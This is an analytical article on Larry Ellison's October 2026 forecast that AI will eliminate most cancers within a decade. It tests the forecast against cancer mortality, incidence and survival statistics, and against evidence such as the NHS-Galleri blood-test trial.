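# Larry Ellison's October 2026 forecast that AI will eliminate most cancers within a decade

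## What Ellison predicted at Oracle AI World

On 27 October 2026 Larry Ellison, co-founder of the American software company Oracle, predicted that artificial intelligence would make most cancers disappear within five years, and certainly within ten. He was speaking in Las Vegas at Oracle AI World, Oracle's annual customer conference, scheduled for 25 to 28 October. *Larry Ellison's AI pitch to Epic hospitals* (Bruce, 2026) gives the date of the talk.

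Ellison, who is 82, started Oracle with partners in 1977 and is now its executive chairman and chief technology officer. He held the same two posts a year earlier, according to The National's *Oracle's Larry Ellison hails Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman as smartest engineers* (2025). He is one of the richest people in the world and is not a doctor or biologist. Oracle became known for databases, business software and cloud computing. It entered medicine on a large scale in 2022, when it bought Cerner, which makes software for patients' records. The business built on that purchase is now called Oracle Health.

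*Most Types of Cancer Will Disappear Within 10 Years* (Or-El, 2026) gives the fullest account of the event. It is in Hebrew, by a reporter who was in Las Vegas for the Israeli news site ynet. After some opening remarks, Seema Verma joined Ellison on stage, and the two talked for the rest of the session. Verma runs Oracle Health and Life Sciences and previously headed the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees public health insurance for older and poorer Americans. They mainly discussed health, but Ellison also proposed taxing robots and paying everyone a "universal high income".

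### The wording

The most widely circulated English version is short. Nagraj (2026), in *AI will bring in universal income and everyone will get wealthier*, which The National published the same evening Las Vegas time, quoted the period as "five to 10 years". In Or-El's report, Ellison expected most cancers to be eliminated within five years and was sure they would be within ten. He also called this the greatest gift that AI would give the world.

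The two versions of the forecast differ slightly. "Five to ten years" allows any date in that range. Or-El's version is bolder, because in it Ellison expects the result within five years, by October 2031, and is certain of it within ten. Both versions have the same outer limit, so October 2036 is the fair date to hold him to.

The Hebrew reports may not preserve Ellison's exact wording, since an anecdote from the same talk, about his child's broken leg, seems to have changed in one of them. *Larry Ellison Says Oracle Health Modules Plug Into Epic* (Smith, 2026), an English account with direct quotations, reports that neither the surgeon at Stanford nor the radiologist could get the X-rays up on the screen, and that it took a systems specialist to do it. *Larry Ellison* (Hatoni, 2026), in the Israeli trade press, reports that the doctor could not interpret the X-ray and the radiologist was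 not available. Smith's version is more likely, because Ellison went on to say that a doctor should be able to ask for an image in plain English and see it at once. The forecast is simpler than the anecdote and so less likely to have been distorted, but its exact wording should not carry much weight in an argument.

### The reasons he gave

To support the forecast, Ellison argued that AI would speed up drug discovery and development, improve diagnosis, and open clinical trials to patients anywhere in the world. Today, trials run mostly at large research hospitals in major cities. He said surgical robots would view a tumour at the level of single cells and could then cut out the cancerous ones with very little harm to healthy tissue. He also said treatment would reach people worldwide, not only the rich in New York or California.

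Oracle already has products or projects related to two of these predictions, those on diagnosis and clinical trials. Smith reports that Oracle has built an NVIDIA AI model into its hospital platform to search CT scans of the lungs for cancerous lesions. Or-El (2026) reports in *Oracle's Vision*, a longer article that followed on 3 November, that Ellison said trials confined to big-city centres do not include a varied enough sample of people. He said Oracle Health's system could connect to hospitals that use competitors' software, so that their patients could enrol from wherever they live. He also mentioned a network of clinical trials in Africa in which Oracle takes part. These reports are not yet evidence that the lung model finds cancers that radiologists miss, or that the network has brought a treatment to patients any sooner.

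The other three reasons were assertions. Ellison's recorded claim about faster drug discovery was general and mentioned no particular drug. He said that as surgical robots improved, they would go from operating well to operating almost perfectly, and at a lower cost. On costs, he said that if labour makes up 80% of the cost of a house, robot builders could make it 80% cheaper. Or-El reports no similar calculation for an operation or a course of chemotherapy, though Ellison's promise that treatment would not be only for the rich depends on prices falling in roughly this way.

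None of the five reasons, as stated, supports a particular date, and this gap matters more than the uneven evidence. Someone could accept all five, including the one about robots, and still have no reason to choose five years over fifteen or thirty.

Or-El cautioned readers that this was Ellison's own far-reaching forecast, not an agreed medical assessment. The November article is more favorable to him, noting that self-driving cars and ChatGPT would have sounded like science fiction two or three decades ago and asking doubters to bear that in mind. The reminder is reasonable, but it leaves out the technologies that never arrived, and it could be used to support almost any forecast. People can also see what a self-driving car can do the day it takes a passenger across town, whereas they have to follow patients for years to learn whether a cancer treatment works, however clever the method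 that produced it.

### His mother's death and the product on offer

When Verma asked why health mattered so much to him, Ellison answered that everything is personal. His mother died of cancer during his first year at the University of Illinois. His family had decided he would become a doctor, and he had read a good deal about medicine. He knew his mother was ill and in hospital, but he was in denial about how serious it was, and her death was an enormous shock. According to Or-El, he described it as one of the hardest experiences of his life.

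The keynote was also a sales presentation. According to Bruce's summary, Ellison pitched Oracle Health's AI modules to hospitals that already run software from Epic, a rival company.

Both companies sell the electronic health record, the software in which a hospital keeps patients' histories, test results and prescriptions. Oracle's *Health data should be as global, accessible as credit cards* describes a demonstration in which a doctor clicks on a patient's name and the chart opens with an AI-written summary of conditions and medications at the top. Hospitals rarely change supplier, because moving the records and retraining the staff is a large undertaking. In Las Vegas, Ellison said a hospital could keep Epic and switch on Oracle's module for cancer care, which would read the existing records through SMART on FHIR, a shared standard that lets outside programs work with a hospital's data.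 He did not claim that Oracle's product was better. Smith quotes him as saying, "Maybe ours is better. Maybe ours isn't."

Oracle's commercial interest bears on Ellison's argument about trials, though it does not make his forecast false. In that argument, patients everywhere would join trials through Oracle Health, so curing most cancers would depend on software that the audience was being invited to buy.

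### The medical concepts

Cancer is a name for well over a hundred diseases. In all of them, a cell acquires changes in its DNA that release it from the normal limits on division, and its descendants multiply and invade the surrounding tissue. Doctors name a cancer after the organ or type of cell in which it began, but its origin determines only part of the treatment. With breast cancer, for example, they test the tumour for hormone receptors and for HER2, a protein that drives growth, and choose drugs based on the results. The cells of a single tumour also differ from one another, because they keep mutating as they divide. A drug may kill nearly all of them but leave a few resistant cells, and the tumour can grow back from those.

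This variety makes the phrase "most cancers" ambiguous. In Or-El's Hebrew, Ellison speaks of most types of cancer, while in Nagraj's English he speaks of most cancers, which could equally mean most cases. The difference matters because cases are spread unevenly across types. Cancers of the breast, prostate, lung and bowel account for about half of all new cases in the United States, and the great majority of types are rare. Medicine could in principle eliminate most cases while most types remain, or the reverse.

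Metastasis is the spread of a cancer from where it began to other organs, and it causes most cancer deaths. Cells break away from the original tumour, travel through the blood or lymphatic vessels, and start new tumours in organs such as the liver, bones or brain. Bowel cancer that has spread to the liver is still bowel cancer, and oncologists choose drugs for it accordingly. A cancer's stage describes how far it has spread. For most solid tumours, it runs from I (small and confined to one place) to IV (spread to distant organs). The stage matters because surgery or radiotherapy can remove or destroy a tumour whose position is known, but cells scattered through the body usually require drugs that circulate in the blood.

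Epidemiologists use rates to track cancer in a population. Incidence is the number of new cancer cases in a year, often given per 100,000 people. The mortality rate is the number of cancer deaths per 100,000 people in a year. If a region of one million people has 4,500 new cases and 1,500 deaths in a year, its incidence is 450 per 100,000 and its mortality rate is 150 per 100,000. The two rates don't always change together. A vaccine that prevents cancer lowers incidence first and mortality later, while a drug that cures cancer lowers mortality without changing incidence.

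Comparisons between years need an adjustment for age, since cancer is mainly a disease of later life and most rich countries are ageing. Statisticians work out the rate in each age group and then average the groups with fixed weights, which they take from a standard population:

adjusted rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r is the rate in an age group and w is that group's share of the standard population. Suppose cancer kills 50 in every 100,000 people under 65 each year and 800 in every 100,000 people over 65. If 15% of the population is over 65, the overall rate is 0.85 × 50 + 0.15 × 800 = 162.5. If the older share rises to 25% and the risk at each age stays the same, the unadjusted rate rises to 237.5. The adjusted rate keeps the original weights and stays at 162.5, so it is the right one for judging whether medicine has got better at preventing cancer deaths.

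Five-year survival is the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, divided by the share of similar people without cancer who are alive after the same period. If 72% of patients are alive after five years, and 90% of similar people without cancer are, five-year survival is 72 ÷ 90, or 80%. Counting it directly takes five years, so the count for people diagnosed in October 2031 will not be complete until October 2036, when the forecast's decade ends.

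A patient can survive for five years, or be in remission, without being cured. In partial remission, the cancer has shrunk substantially. In complete remission, doctors can no longer find it in scans, blood tests or tissue samples, but the patient may still have living cancer cells. A tumour one centimetre across can contain hundreds of millions of cells, and scans miss clusters far smaller than that. Cure means that the disease is gone and will not return. No test can establish this when treatment ends, so doctors infer it from the time that passes without a relapse. How much time they need depends on the cancer. Testicular cancer, if it comes back, mostly does so within two or three years, while some breast cancers return after fifteen or twenty.

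New treatments reach patients through clinical trials, which run in successive phases. In phase 1, researchers look for a safe dose by raising it step by step while they watch for side effects. They usually enrol a few dozen volunteers, who in cancer research are mostly patients for whom established treatments have stopped working. In phase 2, they look for signs of an effect in a somewhat larger group, for instance by measuring how many patients' tumours shrink. Phase 3 is meant to establish how the treatment compares with standard care. Researchers randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to the new treatment or the best existing one, so that a difference in results can be attributed to the treatment rather than to differences between the patients.

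Before a trial begins, researchers choose its endpoint, the outcome it will measure, such as survival or the time until the cancer returns or starts to grow again. If the endpoint of a phase 3 trial is survival, researchers have to wait until enough patients have died to compare the two groups with confidence, which takes longer when the treatments are better. Regulators sometimes approve a cancer drug based on phase 2 results, usually on condition that the company later confirms the benefit.

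## What the disappearance of most cancers would require

Ellison did not say whether he was counting patients, deaths or types of disease, so his forecast has at least four reasonable readings, and it could be badly wrong under one and nearly right under another. It could mean that by 2036 few people will get cancer, that few will die of it, that doctors will be able to cure most types, or that cures for most types will exist but many patients will still be waiting for them.

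In ordinary English, saying that most cancers will disappear suggests that people will stop getting them. Ellison's reasons fit a fall in deaths better, because new drugs, surgical robots and cheaper treatment are all for people who already have cancer.

### The current figures

The American Cancer Society publishes the standard yearly cancer figures for the United States. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026) projects about 2.11 million new cases and 626,000 deaths this year. The age-adjusted mortality rate peaked in 1991 and had fallen by 34% by 2023. Siegel and colleagues calculate that 4.8 million more Americans would have died of cancer if the rate had stayed at its peak. Mortality has fallen by a steady 1.5% a year since 2001, but incidence has risen by 0.2% a year since 2012. Five-year survival rose from 49% for people diagnosed in the mid-1970s to 63% in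 the mid-1990s and 70% in 2015–2021.

The cancer death rate continued to fall between 2023 and 2024, dropping 1.7% from 141.8 to 139.4 per 100,000 (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026, *Mortality in the United States, 2024*). The number of deaths still rose, from 613,352 to 619,876, because the population is growing and aging. A provisional count for 2025 is 622,832 deaths (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026, *Mortality in the United States*).

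*Global cancer statistics 2024* (Sung, Filho and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the WHO's cancer agency and the American Cancer Society, gives the agency's estimates of 20.6 million new cancer cases and 9.8 million cancer deaths worldwide in 2024. It projects 34.4 million new cases a year by 2050. The projection holds today's rates fixed, so the whole increase comes from population growth and ageing. Yearly deaths would reach 17.5 million on the same estimates, according to UICC's *IARC releases GLOBOCAN 2024* (2026).

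The Global Burden of Disease study, a separate research programme, also models future changes in risks such as smoking. Its cancer paper, *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* (2025), estimates 10.4 million cancer deaths in 2023 and forecasts 18.6 million in 2050. Between 1990 and 2023, the age-adjusted death rate fell by 23.9% worldwide, or about 0.8% a year, but rose by 16.6% in lower-middle-income countries. The paper forecasts a further global fall of only 5.6% from 2024 to 2050, or about 0.2% a year. Neither group modelled a sudden medical breakthrough, so these projections are a baseline for Ellison's forecast and cannot refute it.

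### Few deaths

The death rate is the fairest available measure of progress against cancer. Siegel and colleagues prefer it to incidence and survival because changes in screening distort it less.

The speed that the forecast requires follows from a short formula. If the rate falls by a fraction r every year, the share left after n years is (1 − r)^n. If the total fall is f, the share left is also 1 − f, and so

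r = 1 − (1 − f)^(1/n)

"Most" means more than half, so the forecast requires a fall of at least 50%. Over ten years, a 50% fall works out to r = 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or 6.7% a year. "Disappear" suggests a fall closer to 90%. The table compares these rates with the falls that Siegel and colleagues measured in the United States. It also includes President Biden's February 2022 goal of cutting cancer deaths by at least half in 25 years. *Achieving the cancer moonshot in Africa* calls that goal lofty.

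| Death rate | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| **Required** | | |
| Half, Biden's goal | 25 years | 2.7% |
| Half | 10 years | 6.7% |
| Half | 5 years | 12.9% |
| 90% | 10 years | 20.6% |
| 90% | 5 years | 36.9% |
| **Measured** | | |
| All cancers | 2001–2023 | 1.5% |
| Prostate | 1993–2012 | 3.5% |
| Lung | 2013–2023 | 4.1% |
| Melanoma | 2013–2017 | 5.9% |

If cancer mortality keeps falling by 1.5% a year, it will drop 14% in a decade and take about 46 years to halve. Halving it in ten years, the easiest version of the forecast, would require an annual decline more than four times as large. A 90% fall in ten years would require one nearly fourteen times as large.

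Melanoma, a skin cancer, is the most encouraging case in the table. Its death rate had hardly changed for two decades, then fell by 5.9% a year for four years after new drugs for metastatic disease arrived. If the death rate for every cancer fell that fast for ten years, the overall cancer death rate would fall by 46%, which is still less than half. But melanoma's own decline slowed to 1.2% a year after 2017. A likely reason is that a new drug stops lowering the death rate once it has reached the patients it can help, and a further fall then needs another drug.

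Success against a few common cancers would not be enough either. Cancers of the lung, bowel, pancreas, breast and prostate cause the most cancer deaths in the United States, but together they account for just under half of those projected for 2026. Preventing all of those deaths would still narrowly miss the lowest bar. Pancreatic cancer is a particular difficulty because its death rate rose slowly from the mid-1990s and has only recently levelled off.

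The causes of the past decline matter too, since AI can speed up some of them more easily than others. Siegel and colleagues credit less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. The National Cancer Institute's *Annual Report to the Nation* (2025) attributes the progress largely to declines in lung cancer and other cancers that smoking causes. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1964 to 11% in 2023. The death rate from lung cancer among men has dropped by 62% since 1990.

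None of Ellison's five reasons addresses smoking, which will cause about 183,000 American cancer deaths this year, 29% of all cancer deaths in the country. Advances in treatment give his forecast more support. Siegel and colleagues cite one estimate that improved survival at each stage of disease prevented nearly 174,000 deaths between 2010 and 2019, and another that treatment accounts for three quarters of the progress against breast cancer.

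Screening everyone at risk with existing tests would not halve deaths from cervical, bowel, breast or lung cancer. *Shooting for the Moon*, a Canadian modelling study, simulated programmes with that reach. In the simulation, deaths fell by 36.4% for cervical cancer, 21.9% for bowel cancer, 19.2% for breast cancer and 3.1% for lung cancer. Better tests could increase these reductions.

Anyone can check this reading soon after each deadline. Ahmad and colleagues published their provisional figures for 2025 in July 2026. On that schedule, the latest full-year figures will cover 2030 in October 2031 and 2035 in October 2036. If the death rate keeps falling by 1.5% a year, it will be about 127 per 100,000 in 2030 and 118 in 2035. If it fell steadily and halved by 2031, it would be about 78 in 2030. If it halved by 2036 instead, it would be about 102 in 2030 and 72 in 2035.

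A death rate near 127 in 2030 would therefore rule out the five-year version of the forecast. It would not quite rule out the ten-year version, because the rate could fall later, as new drugs reach patients. But it would then have to fall by about 11.6% a year from 2031 to 2036 for all cancers combined, roughly twice melanoma's record.

### Few new cases

This is the most demanding reading of the forecast, because incidence responds more slowly than deaths. A new drug can start saving patients within months, but it doesn't change how many people get cancer. Many tumours take years or decades to grow from the first abnormal cells to something a doctor can diagnose, so many of the people who will be diagnosed in 2034 already have cancer.

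Lung cancer shows how long prevention can take to reduce deaths. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* attributes most of the fall in men's lung cancer deaths since 1990 to people giving up cigarettes, a trend that began in the 1950s. Even a perfect method of prevention, available to everyone tomorrow, would leave many cancers that had already started. Because people aged 65 or over receive 60% of American cancer diagnoses, an ageing population also increases the number of cases, though not the age-adjusted rate.

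Better diagnosis, one of Ellison's reasons, would at first raise cancer incidence by finding cancers that would otherwise have surfaced later or never. Incidence among American men spiked in the early 1990s, when doctors took up the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Siegel and colleagues report that bowel cancer diagnoses in people under 50 have risen by 6.4% a year since 2019, because screening now starts at 45 and picks up tumours that cause no symptoms. Screening can lower incidence where doctors find and remove growths before they turn cancerous, as they do in the bowel and the cervix, but most cancers have no such test.

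Incidence can also fall because doctors look for cancer less, even if people are no healthier. Between 2007 and 2014 the incidence of prostate cancer in the United States dropped by almost 40%, faster than any of the declines in the table above. An expert panel had advised against PSA screening, first for men of 75 and over and then for all men, so doctors found fewer early tumours. Incidence has risen by 2.9% a year since 2014, and diagnoses of prostate cancer that has already spread to distant organs have risen by 5.6% a year since 2011.

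American incidence averaged about 461 cases per 100,000 in 2018–2022, so on this reading it would have to fall to about 230 or lower. Cancer registries, which record every diagnosis in their area, need two to three years to collect and check their figures, and the statistics published in January 2026 ended with 2022. On the same schedule, the latest figures available in October 2031 will be for 2027, and those available in October 2036 will be for 2032. Nobody will therefore be able to confirm by the deadline that new cases have become rare. But if incidence in 2032 is still near 460, it could hardly halve in the remaining four years.

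### Most types curable

Medicine has already passed this test if the threshold is five-year survival above 50%. Siegel and colleagues list survival for 23 common groups of cancer, counting bowel cancer as one. Five-year survival is above 50% in 17 of them, but above 90% in only five: breast, prostate, thyroid and testicular cancer, and melanoma. The six below 50% are cancers of the brain, stomach, lung, liver, oesophagus and pancreas, with pancreatic cancer lowest at 13%. The answer therefore depends heavily on the threshold, and Ellison did not name one.

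Surviving five years doesn't mean a patient is cured, either. Breast cancer has a five-year survival rate of 92% and will still kill more than 42,000 Americans this year. The rate can also rise without anyone living longer, in two ways that matter for a forecast partly about earlier diagnosis.

Lead-time bias can raise five-year survival rates without extending anyone's life. Suppose a man has a tumour that will kill him at 70 whatever his doctors do. If he goes to them with symptoms at 67, he dies within five years of diagnosis. If a scan finds the same tumour at 63, he counts as a five-year survivor but still dies at 70.

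The other is overdiagnosis, the detection of tumours so slow or harmless that they would never have troubled the patient. If 100 people have a dangerous cancer and 50 are alive after five years, the survival rate is 50%. If a new test also finds harmless tumours in another 100 people, all of whom live, the rate rises to 150 out of 200, or 75%, although the same 50 people have died. Treating the harmless tumours can also injure patients. Siegel and colleagues cite a 12-year study in which men who had their prostate removed were seven times as likely to have urinary or sexual complications as other men of their age.

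Both effects appear in real statistics. Pancreatic cancer survival rose from 4% to 13% between the mid-1990s and 2015–2021, partly because scans happened to pick up more of a milder kind of tumour, which has a survival rate of 72%. That kind grew from 4% to 10% of cases, while survival for the common kind is still 8%. Sung and colleagues find that prostate cancer is nearly three times as common in the most developed countries as in less developed ones (34.9 against 13.1 per 100,000 men), yet death rates are almost the same (7.4 against 6.9). Better treatment explains some of that gap, but heavy testing probably explains a large part of it.

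At least part of the rise in survival is real. Death rates from breast cancer, prostate cancer, melanoma, kidney cancer and leukaemia have fallen while incidence rose, which lead time cannot explain. Between the mid-1990s and 2015–2021, five-year survival rose from 17% to 35% for metastatic cancer overall and from 2% to 10% for metastatic lung cancer. These are large gains for patients, but they took about two decades, and 90% of people with metastatic lung cancer still die within five years, setting aside deaths from other causes.

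The best precedent for a drug that transforms the outlook for one type of cancer is imatinib, which American regulators approved in 2001 for chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Nearly all patients have the same genetic fault, which produces a single overactive enzyme that imatinib blocks. Five-year survival rose from 22% for people diagnosed in the mid-1970s to 70% for those diagnosed in 2015–2021, and most patients can now expect a near-normal lifespan. Imatinib and its successors were available for only the last two of the four decades between those groups.

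Even so, the disease has not disappeared. Siegel and colleagues expect 9,650 new cases and 1,170 deaths in the United States this year. Many patients take the tablets for life, so doctors control the cancer more often than they cure it. The disease also makes up less than 0.5% of all new cancer cases, and few other cancers depend so completely on one fault. AI would have to repeat this success for many other cancers, most of them harder to treat.

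Survival statistics will be of limited use for judging the forecast. The latest ones cover diagnoses up to 2021, so those available in October 2036 will probably stop at 2031 and miss any treatment that arrives later. Trials would be better evidence. If the forecast is on track, trials should show by October 2031 that most patients with metastatic lung, bowel or pancreatic cancer are free of disease after two or three years. By October 2036, they would need to show the same result after five years or more in most major cancer types.

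### Cures that exist but reach few people

On the weakest reading, the forecast comes true if scientists find the cures by 2036. This version is the easiest for AI to achieve and the hardest to refute, because someone can nearly always point to a promising result and say that only delivery remains. A fair test would be whether, by October 2036, regulators have approved curative treatments for the cancers that cause most cancer deaths. Strong phase 3 results for several of those cancers by October 2031 would be enough to keep the forecast plausible.

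This reading leaves out a lot, including vaccination against the human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. England began offering the vaccine to girls aged 12 and 13 in 2008. *The effects of the national HPV vaccination programme in England* (Falcaro et al., 2021) compared them with earlier generations at the same ages and found 87% less cervical cancer. No new cancer drug has cut incidence by that much. But the oldest of these women were only about 23 when the study period ended in mid-2019, and cervical cancer is rare at that age.

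The effect is much harder to see across the whole population. The United States licensed its first HPV vaccine in 2006, yet cervical cancer incidence has been flat over the past decade, and deaths have fallen by 0.7% a year since 2003. More than half of the women who develop the disease are 50 or older, and were past the recommended age when the vaccine came out. Sung and colleagues estimate that about 604,000 women worldwide developed cervical cancer in 2024 and 280,000 died of it, 18 years after a vaccine that can prevent most cases became available.

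Existing measures can be slow to reach people even when age is no obstacle. Lung cancer scans reduce deaths among heavy smokers, but only 18% of eligible Americans had one in 2022. Sung and colleagues cite an estimate that 48% of the world's cancer deaths could be avoided with existing medical knowledge, 33% through prevention and 15% through earlier detection and better access to treatment. Avoiding those deaths would bring the world close to the lowest threshold for "most" without any new discovery.

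In Las Vegas, Ellison also promised that treatment would reach people everywhere, not only the rich. By that standard, a cure that exists in 2036 but has reached only a few hospitals would not fulfil his forecast.

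## Ellison's earlier claims: early detection and a vaccine in 48 hours

Ellison had made large claims about medical technology for four years before the forecast, but the deadline was new. In the talks on record from 2022 to 2025, he described what AI would be able to do for cancer patients but is not known to have said by what year. His best-known claim was that AI would help make each patient a cancer vaccine in about 48 hours, which is specific enough to check against what laboratories and hospitals do now.

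### The record from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022, a few months after Oracle completed its purchase of Cerner, Ellison spoke about health for about an hour of his 75-minute keynote at Oracle CloudWorld, the conference Oracle later renamed AI World. Evans (2022) reports in *Larry Ellison Looks Past Amazon and SAP to Biggest Battle Yet* that Ellison wanted a health system that would work in rural Ghana as well as in Los Angeles and warn governments of new epidemics. His partners included MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston. On timing, Ellison said only that the work had to happen in "a reasonable timeframe".

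Ellison made the 48-hour claim at the White House on 21 January 2025, speaking alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank. President Trump was launching Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI data centres in the United States. Business Today's *‘Promise of the future’* (2025) quotes Ellison as saying, "Little fragments of those tumors float around in your blood." According to Fox Business' *Trump's AI deal fueling early cancer detection*, he then said that AI could examine a blood test and find the cancers that seriously threatened a person's health. He said doctors would then sequence the tumour's genes and design an mRNA vaccine for that one patient, which robots could make in about 48 hours.

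It is unclear what the 48 hours covered. In that sentence it was only the time needed to make the vaccine. But Gujarat Samachar's *Can AI develop personalised cancer vaccines in 48 hours?* (2025) also quotes his closing line, in which he imagined a patient having the vaccine "available for you in 48 hours". He called this "the promise of AI", which is less definite than a prediction.

Three weeks later, on 12 February, former British prime minister Tony Blair interviewed him by video link at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. His main proposal was that the United States bring its national data together and feed it to AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’*). For health, The Sociable quotes him listing diagnostic data, electronic health records and genomic data. He also said that AI would fundamentally change medicine, according to Arab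 News' *Governments need centralized AI centers with accurate data for better public services* (2025).

Ellison discussed cancer again in his October 2025 keynote at AI World. He pointed out that dogs can smell cancer and said he was part of a project called "the dog's nose" that was building sensors to do the same. Constellation Research's *Oracle CTO Larry Ellison on AI use cases for healthcare, agriculture* also records an early version of his 2026 claim about surgical robots that see single cells. *Oracle at AI World 2025*, a summary and transcript of the talk, lists faster detection of cancer on scans among his themes.

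None of these claims has missed a deadline, because 48 hours is the time Ellison said it would take to make a vaccine, not a target date. In *Oracle AI World 2025*, analysts at the research firm Forrester considered the 2025 vision very long-term and expected results over "decades, not years". Twelve months later, Ellison forecast that AI would eliminate most cancers in five to ten years.

### Finding tumour fragments in blood

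The first step in Ellison's 48-hour claim, detecting cancer with a blood test, was already commercially available when he described it. Dying cells, including tumour cells, release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Multi-cancer early detection tests check blood for signs of many cancers at once in people without symptoms. The best studied is Galleri, from the Californian company GRAIL. It measures methylation, the small chemical tags on DNA that help to switch genes on and off. The pattern of these tags differs between tissues and changes in cancer. GRAIL trained software to recognise the cancerous patterns and predict which organ they came from, so Galleri already uses AI in roughly the way Ellison had in mind.

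NHS-Galleri, a trial in England's National Health Service, is the first randomised trial of such a test to report results. Researchers recruited about 142,000 volunteers aged 50 to 77 in eight regions (Gibbs, 2026, *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial*). Volunteers gave blood at the start and again after 12 and 24 months, and more than 88% returned for the last sample (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*). Half had their blood tested with Galleri, and all kept their usual NHS screening. GRAIL paid for the trial, and an independent academic group ran it.

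The primary endpoint was the number of stage III and IV diagnoses across 12 types of cancer that doctors often find late, including lung, pancreatic and ovarian cancer. If a test catches cancers earlier, fewer people should later be diagnosed with advanced disease. The researchers hoped for a 20% reduction.

They found none. Late-stage diagnoses were 3% more common in the tested group (rate ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14), according to LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026). Because the interval includes 1, the difference could easily be due to chance. The interval also excludes 0.80, so the trial was large enough to make the hoped-for 20% reduction very unlikely over this period.

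GRAIL has drawn attention to stage IV diagnoses alone, which were 14% lower in the tested group, although Levin-Scherz notes that this difference was not statistically significant either. CLP Magazine reports larger reductions in later screening rounds, 22% in the second and 26% in the third. This trend is plausible because the first round picks up cancers that had already spread before anyone was screened. Since the combined total of stage III and IV diagnoses did not fall, stage III diagnoses must have risen, and some of those patients may have avoided a stage IV diagnosis. But when a trial misses its primary endpoint, a good result in one part of the data does not prove a benefit, though it is a reason to keep following the volunteers.

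GRAIL's September 2026 figure of four to seven times more cancers found than with standard care alone is also easy to misread. In NHS-Galleri, a ratio of that size applies only to cancers found by screening, with 1,173 in the tested group and 290 in the other, according to The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*. Counting all cancers, however doctors found them, the totals were 3,637 and 3,400, a difference of 7%. Most of the cancers Galleri detected would have been found during the trial anyway, though often later and sometimes in an emergency department. Emergency diagnoses were 20% lower in the tested group, which is a real advantage for patients. Some of the extra 237 cancers may be overdiagnoses.

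### How to read a test's accuracy

Three measures describe how accurate a screening test is. Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer who get a positive result. Specificity is the share of people without cancer who get a negative result. Positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who have cancer.

Suppose 10,000 people over 50 take a blood test, and 150 of them have a cancer that doctors will diagnose within a year or so. If the test has a sensitivity of one third and a specificity of 99.5%, both close to what the researchers measured in NHS-Galleri, the results look like this:

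| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 50 | 49 | 99 |
| Negative result | 100 | 9,801 | 9,901 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 50 ÷ 99, or 51%. This matches the NHS-Galleri trial, in which about one person in 100 tested positive and around half of those had cancer. Although the false alarm rate is only 0.5%, about half of the positive results are false alarms because people without cancer greatly outnumber people with it. A negative result offers only limited reassurance, since it lowers a person's chance of having cancer from 1.5% to 1%.

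Predictive value also depends on who takes the test. If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of people tested who have cancer, then

positive predictive value = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

In a younger group with a tenth as much cancer (p = 0.15% instead of 1.5%), the predictive value drops from 51% to about 9%. Ten out of eleven people with a positive result would face scans and perhaps biopsies for a cancer they did not have.

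The main weakness is sensitivity. Small tumours release little DNA, so the test is least sensitive to early cancers, which matter most to Ellison's argument. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), in *One Blood Test for More Than 50 Cancers*, puts Galleri's sensitivity at 16.8% for stage I cancers, so it would miss about five in six of them. Sensitivity for stage IV cancers was about 90% in the same line of research. McGill Office for Science and Society's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* describes two people who took the test. A 54-year-old woman without symptoms learned that she had stage II gallbladder cancer, which has no screening test of its own. A 51-year-old firefighter got a negative result, but an MRI scan then found a very early kidney cancer.

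### Whether earlier detection would prevent deaths

On 23 September 2026, ten outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted unanimously that Galleri was safe, but split six to four on whether it was effective. Seven thought its benefits outweighed its risks, two disagreed and one abstained, according to GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026). The FDA had not announced a decision by 19 October, when Kelly (2026) reported on the test in *5 doctors weigh in on the promise, limitations*.

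Some prominent cancer specialists oppose using it widely. Anthony Letai, the director of the US National Cancer Institute, called multi-cancer tests a "great ideal" but said the data did not support widespread use, and warned that testing a large population with an inadequate test could do harm (*Letai*, The Cancer Letter, 2026). An editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, printed with the trial, gave an "unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether Galleri was ready for population-wide screening.

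The trial was too small to detect a difference in deaths, and researchers are still following the volunteers. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* used English cancer registry data to simulate a trial like NHS-Galleri. In the simulation, late-stage diagnoses fell by 6% to 23% over three years, and cancer mortality fell by 6% to 9% over five years. The real trial did worse on late-stage diagnoses. Even a 9% fall in mortality is far short of halving cancer deaths, the least that Ellison's forecast would require.

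Fewer late-stage diagnoses may not lead to fewer deaths. A pooled analysis compared the two outcomes in screening trials for five types of cancer, and one of the researchers told The Cancer Letter (*Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials*) that it is difficult to predict one from the other for a test that covers many cancers. GRAIL stands by its endpoint and objects that the analysis dealt with screening for single cancers. The objection has some merit, but only counting deaths can settle the question, and that will take years.

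Screening is also limited by the supply of doctors and scanners needed to follow up each positive result, which faster software would not increase. A study in *JAMA*, as summarised by epocrates, found modest delays in cancer diagnosis in the English regions where the trial ran, possibly because the trial's volunteers added to the demand for scans and appointments.

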